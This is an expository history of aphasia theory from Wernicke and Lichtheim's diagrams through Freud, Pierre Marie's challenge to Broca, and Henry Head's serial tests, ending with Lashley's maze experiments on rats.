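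The three routes show which abilities a lesion destroys and which it spares, but they do not explain why patients use the wrong words. If A is destroyed, the route from B through M to the mouth is still intact, so the patient should speak without errors. To explain the errors, Wernicke supposed that B acts on M along two paths at once, directly and through A, and that a break anywhere in the longer path makes the choice of words unreliable. But then a patient with transcortical motor aphasia, whose direct link from B to M is cut, should still be able to speak by way of A. Wernicke could answer that the longer path only makes the shorter one more reliable and cannot work by itself, but the diagram does not show this.

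Damage at M and damage just below it cause aphasias that look the same in the table, so Lichtheim and Wernicke needed other signs to distinguish them. If the damage is below M, the patient still has the word inwardly and can write it. Lichtheim also asked patients to squeeze his hand once for each syllable of a word they could not say. Freud objected that people may count syllables by silently going through the movements of speech, so a patient could fail the test and still know how the word sounds. Lichtheim had also not found a pure case of damage to M to try the test on.

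### Conduction aphasia

In conduction aphasia both centres are intact and only the link between A and M is cut. Wernicke described it in 1874 as a mild disorder. The patient understands everything and can say everything, but often picks the wrong word. Because hearing and understanding still work, the patient notices the mistake, is annoyed by it, and chooses correctly when someone offers several words. A determined patient may learn to rehearse a sentence under their breath before saying it.

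Wernicke explained the errors by proposing that when someone names an object, its look, its feel and the sound of its name add together, with roughly equal strength, to produce the right speech movement. If A is destroyed, the sound contributes nothing. If only the link from A to M is cut, the sound can still contribute indirectly, through the concept, but much more weakly, so the patient should make fewer errors than one who has lost A.

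This description leaves out repetition, which is the function of the link from A to M. Freud pointed out that cutting the link should abolish repetition while leaving speech and understanding intact, and he said that nobody had ever observed such a patient or was likely to. He then considered that the theory might be saved if patients could repeat familiar words by understanding them and then saying them, going from A to B to M. Repetition would then fail only for words the patient didn't understand, such as foreign ones. Freud admitted that nobody had looked for this and that it might sometimes occur.

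The direct link is dispensable for ordinary words because they can take the detour, just as either of the two interchangeable parts in the made-up system is dispensable. Nonsense words can't take the detour, so testing with them shows that the direct link is missing.

But Freud thought the detour raised a new problem. If it is open, the sound of the word can reach M through it and correct the patient's speech, so the patient should not say wrong words. If it is closed, the patient should be unable to repeat words. Wernicke's addition partly answers this, because a weak influence might be enough for repeating a familiar word but too little to prevent slips in conversation. This explanation is coherent, but nobody could measure the strengths involved.

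By 1903 Wernicke had accepted much of this criticism. According to Meyer, he conceded that wrong words alone do not prove that the link is cut, and he was looking for a patient who could speak and understand but could not repeat foreign or nonsense words. Meyer thought Wernicke had to retreat this far because of the known cases of damage to the insula, which might even contradict the whole idea. But Freud's forecast was wrong, since neurologists have now described many people who speak fluently and understand fairly well but repeat badly, a condition still called conduction aphasia. The anatomy is less settled, because some patients can repeat although their arcuate fasciculus appears to be cut.

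### What the diagram achieved

A patient with transcortical sensory aphasia can repeat a sentence correctly without understanding it. The diagram predicts this surprising combination when the link between A and B is cut. Freud, who later attacked the diagram, credited Lichtheim with deducing disorders that nobody had yet observed. He added that Lichtheim had reportedly found patients with each of them, though not many. These predictions were risky, because a physician who examined enough patients might have found that those who cannot understand speech can never repeat it.

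The diagram also changed what it meant to localise a function. Broca had looked for the seat of articulate speech, whereas Wernicke and Lichtheim thought speech had no single seat. In their account, a disconnection could cost a person an ability even if every centre it required was healthy. Levelt counts this treatment of language as a network among the holistic ideas in the history of the subject, although historians usually class Wernicke and Lichtheim as localisers. In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that patient work on aphasia had turned "the darkest confusion into an orderly display".

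### Mixed cases and new centres

Much of the diagram's order came from leaving out patients with mixed symptoms. Wernicke had written in 1874 that mixed cases are more common than pure ones, because disease usually affects a fairly large area, and that the pure types depend on more or less arbitrary anatomical boundaries. Freud added that patients seldom lose one ability completely and keep another intact, and more often have several abilities impaired to different degrees.

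Lichtheim could explain a mixed case by assuming several cuts at once, but this made the diagram much harder to refute. With three abilities that can each be lost or spared, there are eight possible patterns, including normal speech. Single cuts produce five of them. Destroying both A and M removes all three abilities, and cutting both links to B leaves only repetition. Once combined damage is allowed, then, the diagram rules out no pattern of loss. The location of the damage could still show the diagram to be wrong, but only if someone knows where in the brain to look for each link.

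Lichtheim had particular trouble explaining why many patients lose both speech and reading, since they are too numerous for two separate cuts to have coincided by chance. He suggested that these patients had at first lost all their language and had then recovered understanding, which returns most easily. But a physician named Kahler reported a patient who later described having understood everything at a time when he could only bleat and letters looked blurred to him.

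To cover reading and writing, Lichtheim also added a centre for the look of letters and another for the movements of writing. Wernicke redrew the diagram for written language, which yielded seven more disorders. He then removed one link because he thought the evidence was against it, and declared that the corresponding disorder did not exist. The number of disorders therefore depended on which lines the author chose to draw, though it was reasonable to change the theory to fit the evidence. Wernicke was more careful than many. In 1903, Meyer reports, he described a woman of 46 who spoke, understood and read normally but could write almost nothing, and he still declined to infer a special centre for writing.

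Others had fewer doubts. By 1898 the Cincinnati neurologist F. W. Langdon, in *The Aphasias and Their Medico-Legal Relations*, counted "no less than twenty-eight distinct varieties" of speech disorder. He classified them largely by combining the senses with kinds of material, such as words, music, objects and gestures, and he distinguished failing to recognise something from failing to recall it. His list included pantomime blindness and the loss of memory for smells. Langdon acknowledged that nobody had yet recorded some of these as separate disorders, but he still marked positions for the varieties on drawings of the brain, with question marks beside the doubtful ones.

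A physician named Grashey had a 27-year-old patient with a fractured skull who recognised objects but could not name them. In 1885 Grashey considered explaining this by a pathway that was open in one direction and blocked in the other, but rejected the idea because "in this way one could explain any symptom". He then examined the patient more closely and found that the man forgot within moments what he saw and heard.

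### Functions and places

Adolf Kussmaul, a German physician, published his own diagram in 1877, eight years before Lichtheim's. According to Levelt, it was a complicated drawing in several colours and already contained a centre for concepts. But Kussmaul refused to assign its centres and links to parts of the brain. He doubted Wernicke's evidence for the temporal centre and for the role of the insula, and he called the project "modernized Gall doctrine". His main account of speech did not depend on the diagram. It described three stages, in which a person forms a thought and the urge to express it, then finds the words and their syntax, and then articulates them. Wernicke and Lichtheim dealt only with single words.

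Lichtheim's drawing combines a diagram of functions with a map of places, which Kussmaul's refusal keeps separate. A diagram of functions shows which operations an ability needs and which of them supply others, and the evidence for it can come entirely from what patients can and cannot do. A map of places shows where the tissue lies and which fibres connect it, so it needs evidence from anatomy. Someone can be right about the operations and wrong about the places, so the three routes through the house could be correct even if A were spread over half the hemisphere.

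Freud thought that Wernicke's diagram could be mapped onto the brain, because anatomists had confirmed its centres and fibres, but that Lichtheim's could not, because it required pathways that nobody had found. He explained that this matters because two links that are separate in the diagram might run side by side in the brain for much of their length. Normal speech would be unaffected, but a single small injury would cut both links and produce a mixed aphasia. The patient's symptoms would then show which fibres lie close together rather than which operations belong together.

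Many of Lichtheim's followers nevertheless inferred the location of an injury from symptoms. A physician could apply the word "transcortical", which seems to describe where an injury is, to a living patient because the patient repeated words well but spoke little. Autopsies, when they took place, often did not support these names. Meyer writes that Wernicke accepted only one case of pure word deafness, the disorder attributed to a cut between the ear and A, as established beyond doubt. Meyer also found hardly more cases of pure loss of speech from damage below M alone than cases with damage to the cortex itself.

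### Freud's objection

Freud concentrated on transcortical motor aphasia, in which patients can repeat words but cannot produce them unprompted. Lichtheim attributed it to a break in the path between B and M. Freud searched for cases with a known cause, found six, and concluded that they did not support Lichtheim's explanation.

The physician Heubner described a patient who could repeat words and read them aloud but could not understand them or speak unprompted. On Lichtheim's diagram, this requires two cuts, one on each side of B. The autopsy showed extensive softening around Wernicke's area, which separated it from much of the surrounding cortex, and a lentil-sized patch on the third frontal convolution. Freud agreed with Heubner that the small patch could not explain such a severe loss of speech. Freud inferred that people always speak by way of the sounds of words, so the path from thought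 to speech runs through A and there is no direct link from B to M.

The American physician William Hammond described two other patients. One was a Mexican labourer whom a workmate had hit on the temple with a club. He could repeat a few words at a time, and he died the next day with a haemorrhage over the left frontal lobe. The other had been injured in a quarry and could say only "yes" and "no", until Hammond, guessing at his birthplace, mentioned Switzerland and the man excitedly repeated the name. A surgeon removed a fragment of bone that was pressing on the third frontal convolution. The man could speak as soon as he woke from the anaesthetic, which would not have been possible if a pathway had been cut.

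Freud proposed instead that M had been weakened as a whole. He took the idea from the English neurologist Charlton Bastian, who distinguished three degrees of reduced excitability. In the mildest, a centre no longer responds to the will but still responds to other centres and to the senses. In the next, it responds only to the senses, and in the most severe it does not respond at all. A patient in either of the milder states could repeat a word but not produce it at will. Freud thought this fitted the way language fails in general, because partial damage to the speech area makes it do all its work less well. A small injury to the motor cortex sometimes paralyses only the thumb, but no small injury to the speech area removes a particular hundred words and leaves the rest.

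A defender of Lichtheim has several replies. Freud accepted that one of the six patients had a truly transcortical injury, a tumour that had grown inwards from the brain's covering. Another had softening in the white matter next to the third frontal convolution, which might well have cut a link to M, although that patient died after twenty days and the nearby cortex may also have been affected. The evidence from Hammond's patients is thin, since one lived only a day and the other is recorded as repeating a single word. Freud's own theory also implies that destroying A should silence people, because it holds that they can speak only by way of A, yet patients with this damage talk a great deal. Freud acknowledged the difficulty but did not solve it.

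Reduced excitability could also be used to explain away any result, unless someone measured it independently of the symptoms it was meant to explain. Freud did derive one prediction from it, that people recovering from a complete loss of speech should pass through a period in which they repeat better than they speak. He found one patient who fitted this prediction and suspected that clinicians had not looked for others.

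The man whose speech returned after surgery is still hard to explain with Lichtheim's diagram, because his case shows that the diagram's characteristic pattern can occur without a permanently cut connection. But the case counts more against where Lichtheim placed the damage than against the distinction between repeating and speaking at will, which Freud also accepted. Freud still believed in localisation. He proposed one continuous speech region on the left side of the brain, with Broca's and Wernicke's areas at its corners, and he thought that Grashey's patient had a local injury in the centre for word sounds as well as a failing memory.

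## Pierre Marie's challenge to Broca, 1906 to 1908

Freud had rejected much of Lichtheim's diagram but kept Broca's area as one corner of the speech region. Pierre Marie rejected Broca's area altogether. Marie, a Paris neurologist, had worked under Broca as a young man and now worked at Bicêtre, the hospital where Leborgne and Lelong had died. He declared in the subtitle of *Révision de la question de l'aphasie* (Marie, 1906), published on 23 May, that the left third frontal convolution "plays no special role in the function of language". Levelt counts eleven papers in Marie's campaign by the end of 1907.

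### Marie's cases

By 1906 "Broca's aphasia" meant more than the loss of articulate speech that Broca had described. Patients with it spoke little or not at all, but they also had trouble with reading, writing and, to some degree, understanding. The textbook explanation for all of this was damage to the foot, or back end, of the third frontal convolution, where images of speech movements were thought to be stored.

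According to *The Hospital* (March 1907), a British medical journal, Marie claimed to have examined nearly 100 patients with aphasia and performed more than 50 autopsies. He reported patients who had lost Broca's area without becoming aphasic, and others who had typical Broca's aphasia although the area was intact. If a patient speaks normally after losing the area, it was not necessary for speech, at least in that patient. Aphasia in a patient whose area is intact is weaker evidence against Broca, because it shows only that damage elsewhere can also cause aphasia, which is expected if speech depends on several parts of the brain.

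Marie's intern François Moutier reviewed the cases other physicians had published since 1861. In *L'aphasie de Broca* (1908), he set aside 107 stroke cases because the damage extended well beyond the foot of the convolution. In 63 of them, the damage covered the whole territory of the artery that supplies the side of the hemisphere. Only 19 cases remained in which the damage was supposedly confined to the foot or the white matter beneath it, and Moutier rejected all of them.

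Some of Moutier's reasons for rejecting cases were good. Several reports did not describe the deep grey matter, and one patient also had meningitis. Moutier was less convincing about a 43-year-old man whom the physicians Ballet and Boix had described in 1892. The man suddenly became unable to read and the next day could not find his words. His speech began to improve after about two weeks, and he died two weeks later. On the left, the autopsy showed only a shallow patch of damage the size of a small coin, in the groove behind the foot of the convolution. Moutier fairly objected that the right temporal lobe was also badly damaged and that nobody had recorded whether the man was left-handed. But he also argued that this could not be true Broca's aphasia because the man was not paralysed on one side, and he knew of no case without such paralysis. This argument was circular, because rejecting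 every case without paralysis guarantees that none will be found.

Moutier had better evidence from brain tumours. He cited eleven patients who had lost the foot of the convolution to a tumour without any disturbance of speech, three of whom were known to be right-handed. He had refused to accept tumours as evidence for Broca, because nobody can tell how far their pressure reaches. But he could reasonably use them against Broca, because if a patient goes on speaking without the convolution, it does not matter what else the tumour damaged. Broca's defenders replied that a tumour grows slowly enough for the right hemisphere to take over, and Moutier answered that in one patient the compression had developed quickly. Broca's defenders could also suppose that a patient had been left-handed, since about 98 percent of the published reports did not mention handedness.

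### Two regions in place of one

Marie thought that Broca's aphasia was two disorders occurring together. Moutier put this as a formula:

Broca's aphasia = anarthria + aphasia

Marie used "anarthria" to mean the inability to articulate words although the muscles of speech are not paralysed. The patient still understands, reads and writes. *The Hospital* criticised the choice of word because physicians already used it for poor articulation caused by paralysis. According to Marie, aphasia proper has only one form, the one Wernicke had described. It affects understanding, reading and writing together, and always involves some loss of intelligence.

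Marie assigned aphasia to Wernicke's region, which for him included the back of the upper two temporal convolutions and the neighbouring part of the parietal lobe. He assigned anarthria to a "quadrilateral" around the lenticular nucleus, a mass of grey matter deep in the hemisphere. Clarke (1909), in *Medicine*, summarising a review by the neurologist James Collier, gives its borders. The front and back borders are vertical planes through the front and back edges of the insula, the outer border is the surface of the insula, and the inner border is the fluid-filled ventricle. A narrow band of fibres, the isthmus, connects the quadrilateral with Wernicke's region. Damage in front of the isthmus was supposed to cause anarthria, damage behind it aphasia, and damage on both sides Broca's aphasia.

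Marie moved the centres but did not abolish them, although Levelt treats his papers as the start of a holistic movement. Marie's boundary at the isthmus implies a double dissociation between articulation and understanding, as Wernicke's two centres did. Moutier wrote that it was legitimate to recognise a language zone, and attributed the pure loss of reading to damage in the territory of a different artery.

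Marie was a holist only about Wernicke's region. He denied that it contains separate stores for the sounds of words and their written forms. He thought damage to any part of it weakens language as a whole, and the abilities learned last disappear first. Collier considered this the most important part of Marie's work. Physicians had often disagreed about whether a patient had motor or sensory aphasia, and Collier thought different degrees of damage to a single centre explained such patients more easily than the old diagrams did.

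### One artery

Marie's best argument was his explanation of why so many people with aphasia have damage in Broca's area. The middle cerebral artery supplies Broca's area through one branch and the regions behind it through others. A blockage usually occurs in the main artery before the branch to Broca's area, so it cuts off blood to all of these regions at once. Broca's area would therefore be damaged in most people with aphasia even if it contributed nothing to speech.

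Suppose speech depends only on the region behind Broca's area, and a physician has examined 100 stroke patients. The numbers are made up.

| Damage | Patients | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area and the region behind | 65 | lost |
| only the region behind | 5 | lost |
| only Broca's area | 10 | normal |
| neither | 20 | normal |

Of the 70 people who have lost their speech, 65 have damage to Broca's area. That is thirteen favourable cases for every exception, and Broca had said he would be satisfied with twelve or fifteen. Of the 30 who still speak, only 10 have damage there. The evidence for Broca's area looks strong even though the area does nothing, and another thousand patients with the same pattern of strokes would not weaken it. Only the 15 people who have lost one region and kept the other can reveal the mistake, and a physician will miss it by assuming that the 10 who speak are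 left-handed and that the brains of the 5 who don't were badly dissected.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error can be with modern methods. Researchers who map a deficit usually divide each brain scan into small cubes and test, for each cube, whether people with damage there have the deficit more often than people without it. Using scans of 581 people with strokes, Mah and colleagues chose one cube and pretended that some function depended on it alone. They marked a patient as impaired if the stroke had reached that cube, ran the usual test, and compared the location it identified with the cube they had chosen. They did this for 90,469 cubes.

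The centre of the region the test identified was on average 15.7 millimetres from the correct location, far enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the layout of the arteries. Functions that depended on the cortex tended to appear in the deep white matter, and those in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery.

In a more realistic simulation, a patient usually had the deficit if the stroke had destroyed at least a fifth of either the back part of Broca's area or the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe. The usual test instead placed the function in the upper temporal lobe. This can happen when strokes destroy a different piece of the important area in each patient but nearly always the same piece of an irrelevant neighbour. Damage to the neighbour then matches the deficit better than damage to the area that causes it, and adding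 patients only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Mah and colleagues recovered both areas with a method that analyses the whole pattern of damage at once, but they warn that it needs hundreds or thousands of patients and may fail when more areas are involved.

These results cannot show where speech is located, because the deficits were simulated. They support Marie's warning, but it applies equally to his own centres. The middle cerebral artery also supplies Wernicke's region and much of the quadrilateral. Moutier reported that autopsies of people with Broca's aphasia always showed damage to both, but large strokes would produce that result wherever speech was located. Marie had also moved articulation from the cortex to the deep parts of the hemisphere, and the simulated functions shifted in the same direction.

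### Dejerine, Collier and the cut fibres

Jules Dejerine, a leading French authority on aphasia, published two replies in 1906. Collier cited cases from Dejerine and others in which careful microscopic examination had shown damage to the third frontal convolution in people with Broca's aphasia. These cases countered the complaint that earlier pathologists had been careless, but they countered the argument about the artery only if the damage was confined to the convolution. Moutier also dismissed two of Dejerine's cases because, he said, the patients' speech muscles were partly paralysed.

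The physicians Chauffard and Rathery reported a case with much smaller damage, which *The Cortical Lesion for Motor Aphasia* (1909) presents as a vindication of Broca. A woman of 61 came home from shopping, felt ill, sat down, and could no longer speak. She understood everything and followed simple instructions, but when she tried to answer she made only unintelligible sounds. She died ten days later. The main damage was a patch of softened tissue at the foot of the left third frontal convolution and just behind it. A clot had blocked the branch of the artery that supplies the convolution.

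The article first describes the damage as "exactly localised" to the foot of the convolution, but later lists three smaller patches. Two were the size of a pea, one in the front of the insula and one close to it, and the third was in the second frontal convolution. Moutier had already rejected the case in 1908, arguing that the limits of such a recent stroke are impossible to determine and that damage to the insula must have reached the lenticular zone. The second objection is weak because the autopsy found the deep grey matter healthy, although a lesion in the insula does touch the edge of Marie's quadrilateral. The ten days between the stroke and her death are a bigger problem. People usually recover from damage confined to Broca's area within weeks, so nobody can tell whether this woman would have spoken again.

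The same article also offers a general reply to Marie. Damage to the fibres that leave Broca's area should have the same effect as damage to the area itself, just as cutting a tree's trunk close to the root affects the branches in the same way as destroying the root. A person with Broca's aphasia may therefore have a normal convolution with a cut just beneath it.

Collier applied this argument to the quadrilateral. Fibres from the third frontal convolution pass through it, so damage there might cause anarthria by cutting them. He also thought it unlikely that the lenticular nucleus controls speech, because he believed it had little or no direct connection with the cortex. He concluded that Marie had "not proved his case" for moving the motor centre, and that the third frontal convolution was still an important part of the speech system. Anatomists have since found that the cortex sends many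 fibres to the lenticular nucleus, but this does not affect Collier's argument about the cut fibres.

Cut fibres can explain why people with an intact Broca's area lose their speech, but not why people who have lost the area go on speaking. Broca's defenders attributed those cases to left-handedness or to help from the right hemisphere. Between them, the cut-fibre explanation and these exceptions allow a localisation claim to be reconciled with almost any autopsy finding, so it was important to check independently where the fibres ran.

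### Three meetings in Paris

Marie and Dejerine had been enemies for years. Dejerine had once demanded that Marie retract an article on a disease of the spinal cord or fight a duel, according to *The Duels of Pierre Marie and Jules Dejerine* (Teive, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020). Their seconds settled the matter by letter in the last days of 1892. The Neurological Society of Paris devoted three meetings to the argument over aphasia, on 11 June, 9 July and 23 July 1908, according to *Aphasia's quarrel* (Lechevalier, 2017). About 25 people took part.

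The June meeting dealt mainly with symptoms. Marie and Dejerine disagreed about which patients counted as aphasic. Marie said that a person who could not articulate words but could understand, read and write had anarthria, not aphasia. Dejerine called the same condition subcortical motor aphasia. They could therefore agree about what a patient could do and still disagree about how many kinds of aphasia there were.

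The July meeting on anatomy produced the most useful evidence. Augusta Dejerine-Klumpke, an expert on brain anatomy and Dejerine's wife, used prepared brains to show that the two parts of Broca's area lie between the front and back planes of Marie's quadrilateral. Marie had missed this because he usually drew the quadrilateral on a horizontal slice that passed below them. She also argued that the upper, front and outer part of the quadrilateral contains fibres running to and from Broca's area, and that damage to these fibres could cause Broca's aphasia. This gave the argument about cut fibres independent support. It did not show that the fibres were responsible in any particular patient, but Marie could no longer assume that damage in the quadrilateral had spared Broca's system.

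In *Dejerine, Marie and anatomical errors of great neurologists*, Iwata (2019) thinks the meetings reached no significant agreement partly because Marie misidentified Broca's area on a horizontal slice of the brain. He found the same mistake in the Dejerines' anatomy textbook. Neither side could therefore reliably judge whether a lesion on such a slice had touched the area.

At the last meeting they argued about whether the brain stores images of words. Moutier had already written that breaking thought down into images replaces one mystery with many, but Marie had little to offer instead of images. When his colleagues pressed him on what kind of intelligence people with aphasia lose, he suggested things learned through formal teaching, such as arithmetic. That doesn't fit people who can no longer understand speech very well, since children learn to understand speech without lessons.

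Levelt writes that neither Marie nor Dejerine had changed his position by the end of the debate. Their theories were closer than the quarrel suggests. Krestel (2013), in *Language and brain*, explains that the Dejerines thought language depended on a network, and that damage anywhere in the language zone impaired all uses of language to varying degrees. Marie believed much the same about Wernicke's region. They mainly disagreed about whether the zone extends forward to the third frontal convolution and whether it contains images of words. Most of the available brains could not settle the first question, because a large stroke had damaged areas at both the front and back.

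### Leborgne and Lelong again

In November 1906 Marie turned to the brains of Leborgne and Lelong, the two patients on whom Broca had built his theory. Sholomovich (1907), in *Pierre Marie. Reconsideration of the question of aphasia*, reports that Marie wanted to convince readers that neither brain supported a speech centre in the third frontal convolution. Marie argued that Leborgne's damage was far too widespread to support one, since it included large parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. He thought that Lelong had no lesion in the convolution and that Broca had mistaken the shrinkage of old age for one.

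The later scans of Leborgne's brain support Marie's formula, since they show damage in both the quadrilateral and Wernicke's region. But so much of the hemisphere was damaged that the case also fits most other theories.

Marie had some reason for his view of Lelong. In 1907 he and Moutier presented two brains from old people in which ordinary shrinkage had left what looked like a lesion in or near the third frontal convolution. Moutier told the July meeting that Broca had scratched Lelong's brain with his fingernails while removing the membranes. But the scans show that Lelong had a real lesion in the convolution as well as severe shrinkage, which would not explain why he lost his speech when he collapsed. Lelong's case is also a problem for Marie's theory, because neither the lenticular nucleus nor the insula had a lesion.

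Accounts differ on whether Marie cut Leborgne's brain. Pearce, a retired neurologist who writes on medical history, states without a reference that he did, and that he found damage in the white matter and in the external capsule, a thin layer of fibres beneath the insula. Judging by the brain's later condition, Marie almost certainly did not slice it, though a small cut remains possible. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Louis Victor Leborgne ou Monsieur Tan* reports that the entire brain later went through a CT scanner, and Dronkers and colleagues could follow the main grooves of its surface in 2007. Marie could have seen some of the deep damage without cutting, since Broca had already looked into the interior through an opening.

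### How Marie's claims have fared

Marie was wrong in his most famous claim, that the third frontal convolution has no special role in language, because even damage confined to Broca's area disturbs speech for a time. But he was right that losing the area does not by itself cause the severe and lasting disorder that physicians called Broca's aphasia.

Marie's claim that there is only one true aphasia has not held up either. A general weakening of language does not explain why repetition suffers most in conduction aphasia. He also did not show that aphasia is a disorder of intelligence, because he never said clearly what kind of intelligence he meant. But his denial that the brain keeps separate stores of word images was a reasonable criticism of the diagrams, since autopsies could show where the damage was but not what the tissue had contained.

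The argument about the artery was sound, and stroke researchers still face the problem. The argument weakened Broca's evidence but did not show that Marie's own centres were in the right places.

Marie's claim about the quadrilateral is the hardest to judge. Krestel notes that damage below the cortex tends to cause longer-lasting Broca's aphasia than damage to the cortex, so Marie was right to look deeper than the convolution. But this finding would be the same whether the deep tissue produces articulate speech or only carries fibres that other regions need to produce it. Marie inferred from the effects of damage to the quadrilateral that the function was located there.

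## Henry Head's attack on the diagram makers and what became of it

Marie had some followers in France, but Levelt names only one outspoken sympathiser in England, the London neurologist Henry Head. Head also admired Jackson, and in 1915 he republished Jackson's papers on aphasia, which most neurologists had ignored. Head's two-volume *Aphasia and Kindred Disorders of Speech* (1926) opens with a history that has a chapter on Jackson, followed by chapters called "The diagram makers", "Marie the iconoclast" and "Chaos".

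Head took from Jackson the view that people with aphasia have trouble using words to say something, rather than having lost a stock of words. Jackson also thought that brain damage affects voluntary processes, which people acquire late, before it affects older and more automatic ones. He called this dissolution. Head therefore designed his tests to find out under what conditions a patient could still use a word.

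### Soldiers with gunshot wounds

Most patients in the older literature were elderly people who had had strokes. Many tired quickly, and some had other damage, as Lelong did. During the First World War, Head was able to study young officers and soldiers with gunshot wounds to the head. They had been healthy until they were hit, they were alert and willing to be tested, and many improved over months, so Head could examine the same man repeatedly. He published his first long report on them in 1920.

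These wounds also avoided Marie's problem of the shared artery, because a bullet's path does not depend on the blood supply. A series of patients with gunshot wounds should therefore include more people who lost Broca's area but kept the regions behind it, or the reverse.

But a sample of wounded men is also biased, because a man whose wound reached the deep structures of the brain was less likely to live long enough for Head to test him. Head also had much better evidence about what his patients could do than about which parts of their brains were damaged. He had few autopsies and usually inferred the damage from the position of the hole in the skull, which does not show how far splinters of bone, bruising or infection had spread.

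### The serial tests

Head thought that earlier physicians had asked too few questions. If a patient failed to name a key, they recorded that he had lost the word, although he might have named it a minute later. Head laid out a small set of familiar objects and went through them in a fixed order several times, for 18 to 24 trials in all. He repeated this series with different tasks, in which the patient named each object, pointed to it on hearing its name, pointed to it on reading its name, or wrote its name. Other series used colours, the hands of a clock, and coins that the patient dropped into numbered bowls. In another, the patient copied Head's movements as Head touched his own eye or ear with one hand.

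An invented example shows what the repetition adds. A patient names six objects four times each and gets 16 of the 24 answers right.

| Object | Right answers if two names are gone | Right answers if naming is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| pencil | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| key | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| penny | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| matches | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| scissors | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| knife | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

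A physician who tested each object only once would probably find about four right and two wrong in either condition, and could not tell the two apart. Four rounds would distinguish them easily, because if each answer independently had a two in three chance of being right, the chance that every object would come out either always right or always wrong is about 1 in 12,000.

Head's patients answered inconsistently. A man would name an object in one round of testing and fail to name it in the next, or pick out an object when he heard its name but be unable to name it himself. Head concluded that the injury had not destroyed images of particular words, because a destroyed image could not come back a minute later.

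Head's result is a good argument against a store of words that loses its contents one by one. It is a weaker argument against Lichtheim's diagram, because a damaged link between two healthy centres might carry a signal only sometimes. Bastian's idea of a centre with reduced excitability, which Freud had adopted, also predicts inconsistent answers. Head's result therefore leaves open whether there are centres.

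Head's test of consistency was useful, but he assumed that everyone with aphasia would be inconsistent, and some patients are not. In the 1970s the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice used consistency to distinguish two kinds of damage. A patient who fails on the same words every time has probably lost the knowledge itself, while one who fails on different words each time probably still has the knowledge but cannot reliably reach it. People whose temporal lobes gradually waste away often fail on the same words each time.

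### The charges of 1926

Head accused the diagram makers of deducing the types of aphasia from their diagrams, then distorting or ignoring whatever in their patients did not fit. He also thought they were wrong to assume that the brain divides its work into ordinary activities such as speaking, reading and writing. His patients seldom lost one of these activities while keeping the rest intact. A man who had trouble finding names, for example, had it when speaking, writing and trying to follow a request.

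The accusation was fair to some of them, such as Langdon, who had marked places on the brain for disorders that nobody had yet recorded separately, and Lichtheim, who could explain almost any mixed case by adding another cut to his diagram. It was unfair to others, such as Wernicke, who had refused to infer a writing centre from a woman who could do almost everything but write. In 1909 Hugo Liepmann, one of Wernicke's students, had already answered the same complaint from Marie by asking, as Levelt reports, "where is the rigid dogma" that was supposed to rule the leading minds.

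Head went on to deny that the brain has any centres for language. He accepted only that there are "certain places where an organic lesion of the brain can disturb speech", each in a specific way. This is Jackson's distinction between locating damage and locating speech. Head's position is consistent, because those places might hold pathways or supply something that the rest of the brain needs. But he still had to explain what happens in the brain when someone speaks, and he mostly offered images. He compared speech in the brain to "a prairie fire" that spreads between bushes and goes out if someone clears all the fuel at any one point.

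The comparison does not support Head's case. If clearing any one point stops the fire, damage at any point should have the same effect, but Head had just said that damage in different places disturbs speech differently. To explain the differences, he would have needed several fires or different kinds of bushes, and a drawing of which ones burn in which order would look much like the diagrams he was attacking.

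### Four types and their places

Head replaced motor and sensory aphasia with four types, each named after the aspect of language that was most impaired. He also recorded where the brain damage tended to be.

| Type | Main difficulty | Usual site of damage on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | forming words, whether aloud or silently | the lower part of the convolution behind Broca's area, and its neighbours |
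| Syntactical | putting words together in order; speech is fluent but turns to jargon | the upper temporal lobe |
| Nominal | finding names and grasping what a name refers to | around the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe |
| Semantic | grasping the point of a sentence, a story or a plan whose words are understood | around the supramarginal gyrus, just in front of the angular gyrus |

Lichtheim would have expected the first two rows. A patient who struggles to form words has damage low in and around the frontal lobe, and a patient who talks fluent jargon has damage in the upper temporal lobe. Head had renamed the disorders and described them better, but he placed the damage roughly where the diagram makers had. A surgeon could have used his table to guess where a bullet had gone, as Lichtheim's followers had used theirs.

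Head could reply that a site of damage is not a centre. That is true, but it applies equally to the evidence for the older centres, so the disagreement was no longer about the observations. Head's real addition was the semantic type of aphasia, because the diagrams dealt only with single words and could not represent the difficulty of a man who understands every word of a joke but doesn't get it.

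### Head's tests on people without aphasia

In 1935 Theodore Weisenburg and Katharine McBride of Philadelphia reported that Head's tests did not distinguish people with aphasia from people without it. According to Levelt, people without aphasia did no better than patients on many of the tests. One of these was probably the test in which the patient faces another person and copies their movements with the correct hand, which requires reversing left and right.

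This finding weakens Head's classification more than it weakens his argument from inconstant answers. Head had sorted his patients partly by their failures on tasks that healthy people also often fail, and a physician can learn nothing about the wound from such failures. But healthy people seldom fail to name a key, so a patient who names it in one round and not in the next still has a problem that losing the word cannot explain.

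Weisenburg and McBride did not return to the diagrams. They wrote that "it is impossible to localize language" and had no doubt that it results from the entire brain. They also rejected the idea, shared by Jackson, Marie and Head, that aphasia is fundamentally one intellectual disorder, and they found many types. They disagreed with Jackson's theory of dissolution because their patients did not behave in a generally more primitive way.

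Levelt finds little positive theory in Head beyond the striking sentences, notes that Head ignored nearly all the psychology and linguistics of his time, and concludes that he added nothing to Jackson's work or to the diagnosis of aphasia. Levelt is right about the theory, but he undervalues Head's method. Head tested one person many times with the same material in several forms, which few of the diagram makers had done and which is now normal practice.

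### Lashley's rats

The best experimental evidence for holism came from rats. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Karl Lashley destroyed parts of the cortex, varying the place and amount from rat to rat, and counted the errors the rats made in learning several mazes of different difficulty. The hardest maze had eight blind alleys.

In that maze, the number of errors rose with the amount of cortex destroyed. The correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would mean the errors followed the amount of damage perfectly and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. So the amount of damage accounted for a little over half of the variation in errors between rats. Where the damage was made no clear difference. In the simplest maze, damage mattered much less.

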